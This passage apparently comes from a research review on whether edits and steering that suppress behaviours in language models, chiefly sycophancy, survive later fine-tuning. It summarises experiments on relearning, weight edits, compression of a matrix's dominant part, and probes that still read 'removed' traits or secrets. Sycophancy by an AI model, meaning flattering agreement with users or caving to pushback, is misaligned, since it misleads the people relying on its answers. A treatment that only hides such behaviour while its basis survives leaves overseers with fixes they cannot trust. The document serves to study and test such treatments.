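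| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Twists returned faster in the models that had once written them, but the percentages are consistent with samples of only 16 stories, so 56% against 31% may be nine stories against five. The training loss is stronger evidence. In the models that had once written twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

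The twist experiment retrained the models on twists, so it shows that they had kept an ability. Sycophancy is an inclination, and the ability behind it is trivial, since any assistant can write "You're right, the answer is (B)" and should do so when the user is right. We would therefore learn little if a treated model quickly relearned sycophancy from sycophantic examples, but more if the sycophancy returned after training on data without them. Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a superficially unrelated task could also remove a safety wrapper.

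### Fast and slow returns

If sycophancy returns quickly during further training, something useful for producing it survived the earlier intervention. The quick return doesn't show what survived, or that the developer should have removed it. The surviving part could be the model's internal record of the user's opinion, which a good assistant needs.

A slow return is also ambiguous, as Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They took small models trained on an artificial grammar and fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the other half, but their ability to interpret those rules in a prompt lasted orders of magnitude longer.

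The two changes have different causes. With Adam, a common training algorithm, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, η. If the data keeps pushing the weight in one direction, it moves about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, many cancel out and it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance D is therefore

- D/η under a consistent push,
- D²/η² under random pushes.

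Cutting the learning rate to a third should make the first kind of change take three times as long and the second take nine times as long. In the experiments, the models' output followed the first pattern and their internal representations the second. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate, as developers often do, therefore leaves an especially long period in which a behaviour has disappeared but the representations that support it remain.

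During that period, most of the deleted rules were much quicker to relearn than to learn from scratch. After far longer fine-tuning, this advantage had disappeared for all but the highest level of the grammar. But relearning had begun to slow while a probe could still read the old representations almost perfectly. Continued fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less probable, and the later training first had to undo that. A treated model might likewise be slow to become sycophantic again because the treatment strongly suppressed the behaviour, not because it removed the behaviour's basis.

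The relearning result comes from a single run, but Luo and colleagues found something similar with ordinary text. A model trained on English and French, then only on English, stopped writing French within 100 steps. It recovered French immediately if it was given French text again soon afterwards, but much less readily once its representations of French had deteriorated. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports that recovery in a small network also depended on which parts the researchers allowed to change.

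### Short answers written into the weights

Steering normally stops when someone removes the vector, but a related edit can be made directly to the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made such edits to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and then trained the models further. One edit shortened the models' answers.

The team found a direction d, of length 1, by comparing activations with and without an instruction to be very brief. They then changed the matrices that write to the residual stream:

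W' = W + a·d(dᵀW)

The product dᵀW determines the matrix's output along d. The edit multiplies this component by 1 + a and leaves the rest of the output unchanged.

The researchers trained one copy of each edited model on example answers and another with reinforcement learning. The table shows the average number of tokens in answers to 300 questions that called for long explanations but came with an instruction to be brief.

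| Model | Original | Edited | After example answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

After training on example answers, SOLAR's answers returned to their original length, and Qwen3's regained about 70% of the length they had lost, though that was only ten tokens. The Llama models' answers stayed as short as the edit had made them or became shorter. After reinforcement learning, all five models' answers stayed short.

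Glass and colleagues decline to compare the two kinds of training because each used different data. Training on example answers also ran for more than twice as many steps, at ten times the learning rate. The results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning disturbs such edits less.

Comparing each model only with its original length can be misleading, because later training may itself change answer length. The team checked this for reinforcement learning, which shortened the unedited models' answers from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens on average. Before that training, the edit shortened answers by 47.1 tokens. Afterwards, the edited models' answers were 36.5 tokens shorter than the unedited models', so about three-quarters of the effect remained. The paper's own measure, which uses the original length throughout, puts the remaining effect at 103%.

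The other kind of training has no such check on answer length. If the example answers alone would have brought Llama 3.1's answers down to 70 tokens, the edit may have stopped working in that model without anyone noticing. If they would have made SOLAR much wordier than it originally was, the edit may still have been keeping its answers down to 128 tokens.

### The edit was still there

SOLAR's longer answers did not come from training that reversed the edit. To check, the team measured how far the edited matrices had returned to their original strength along d:

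ρ = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

A ρ of 0 means the strength is where the edit left it, and 1 means it is back to its original level. For answer length, ρ never exceeded 0.001. The later training changed the matrices more along d than along random directions, but these changes did not cancel the edit. In separate experiments on refusals, training on example answers also restored much of the old behaviour while leaving the edit almost intact.

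Something else in the model must have changed to make up for the edit. Glass and colleagues suspect that the behaviour returned through other pathways, but they didn't trace them, and they measured only the kinds of matrix they had edited. They also didn't test whether applying the edit again would shorten SOLAR's answers a second time. If it did, the direction would still control length, and the later training would only have added something that offset the edit.

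After the later training, the intervention was still visible in SOLAR's weights, but the length of its answers suggested that the training had undone it. Neither observation settles whether the edit had removed the model's disposition to write at length. The disposition may have survived the edit and affected the output by another route, or the later examples may have taught it again. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't compare how quickly the long answers returned with how quickly a model without the disposition would learn to write them.

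### One matrix

An edit to a single matrix can also reduce sycophancy, according to Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, which appears on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML. Noël tested 11 open assistant models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The edit acts on a matrix W in one of the multilayer perceptrons. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

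The first part measures how far the input extends along v₁, scales the result by σ₁, and writes it along u₁. The others do the same for their own directions, in order of decreasing strength. Noël compressed the dominant part. In ten of the models, this lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and stronger compression lowered it further. Amplifying that part instead raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. Compressing and amplifying therefore had opposite effects, whereas adding and subtracting Panickssery's vector in Llama 2 both lowered agreement.

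The edit failed on Mistral 7B v0.3. Noël had predicted this from the model's weights, where compliance seems to be spread over many directions.

Finding the cause of sycophancy in a multilayer perceptron is surprising, because patching the perceptrons had almost no effect in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments. The results may be compatible, since changing the dominant part of a matrix may alter much of what later heads receive. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël reports trade-offs with capabilities when the compression is strong, and proposes a way to calculate a safe strength from the weights. On one small model, Gemma 4 E2B, the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

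This edit is more likely to count as removing the disposition than a vector added while the model runs. This is partly because the edit is permanent, but a developer could also make a vector permanent by storing it in a bias term. The more important difference is that compression scales the effect of each input, while a vector adds the same amount whatever the input. Suppose σ₁ is 10 and the inputs from two users, who favour (B) and (D), have components of 0.5 and 0.1 along v₁.

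| | User favours (B) | User favours (D) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output along u₁ | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| After adding −3 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| After halving σ₁ | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Only halving σ₁ reduces the difference between the users. If this part of the matrix helps turn the user's opinion into an answer, shrinking it weakens the cause of sycophancy.

A permanent edit can still leave much of its target in place. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited one weight matrix to remove a memorised secret. A probe could still read the secret perfectly from the edited model, and a single step of training on the secret brought it back. The unedited model needed two steps to pass the same threshold. A short secret may be easy for any model to learn, so the step count is weaker evidence than the probe result. The brevity edit is a closer parallel because it also multiplied what the weights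 write along one direction. It didn't stop SOLAR's responses from returning to their old length.

Noël's two abstracts describe tests of dose, amplification and capability, with sycophancy measured by forced choice, but they mention no further training. They also mention no tests with users who are right or with content-free pushback, and no probe for the user's opinion after the edit. They don't separate how strongly a user's claim pushes the model from how firmly the model holds its answer.

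### Retraining a model treated for sycophancy

No one appears to have published a retraining test on any model treated for sycophancy. In a study that came close, *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on sycophantic answers while adding a sycophancy direction to the activations, a variant of preventative steering. After they removed the direction, the largest model gave sycophantic answers 62% less often than after ordinary fine-tuning. They call this reduction persistent, meaning only that it outlasts the steering, and say it may not survive additional training.

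Pandey treated two models with direct preference optimisation and then probed them, but did not train them further. The probes carried over to bare statements about as well as they did in controls given a sham version of the training, within a margin set in advance. Pandey suggests that the treatment could fail under prompts that restore the path to agreement. Further training would be another way to test whether the treatment holds.

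Data for such a test is hard to choose because training on examples with no visible sycophancy can still make a model more sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B gave up 32% of its correct answers under pressure after preference training, up from 12% before. The training data contained no visible sycophancy. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples had a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually just asking for an update.

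The sycophancy seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the data, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one on the same test. Training only on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while swapping the preferred and rejected answers produced a rate of 0.6%. The size of the effect depends on the measure. Yang and colleagues used more elaborate rebuttals and found only a small rise at the same stage of the same model. Still, someone who retrained a treated model on this data could easily mistake newly learned sycophancy for a return of the original behaviour.

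Training on the preferred answers without the rejected ones had less than half the effect, so it would be a safer choice. The untreated model should also go through the same training. Suppose the treatment lowers sycophancy from 60% to 10%. If the later training then moves the untreated model from 60% to 62% and the treated one from 10% to 45%, the data can hardly have taught the behaviour by itself, and much of what produced the original sycophancy probably survived the treatment. If both models gain about 20 points, the data may be teaching sycophancy. The researchers should also run the comparison on prompts resembling the earlier training data, because a behaviour can still appear in response to such cues after training on good examples.

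To complete the test, researchers would need a model that never had the disposition. Such a model may not exist for sycophancy towards stated opinions, because even the base models that Yao and colleagues tested shifted towards those opinions. Testing with "Are you sure?" is more promising, because the base models that could be measured mostly kept their answers. Researchers could treat an assistant until it resisted such challenges as well as its base model does, then give both the same further training and see which begins to back down first. Even then, the assistant might change sooner only because it already knows how to hold a conversation. To rule that out, the researchers would need another assistant that was trained from the same base model but never learned to back down. All the later versions that Yao and colleagues tested had learned to do so.
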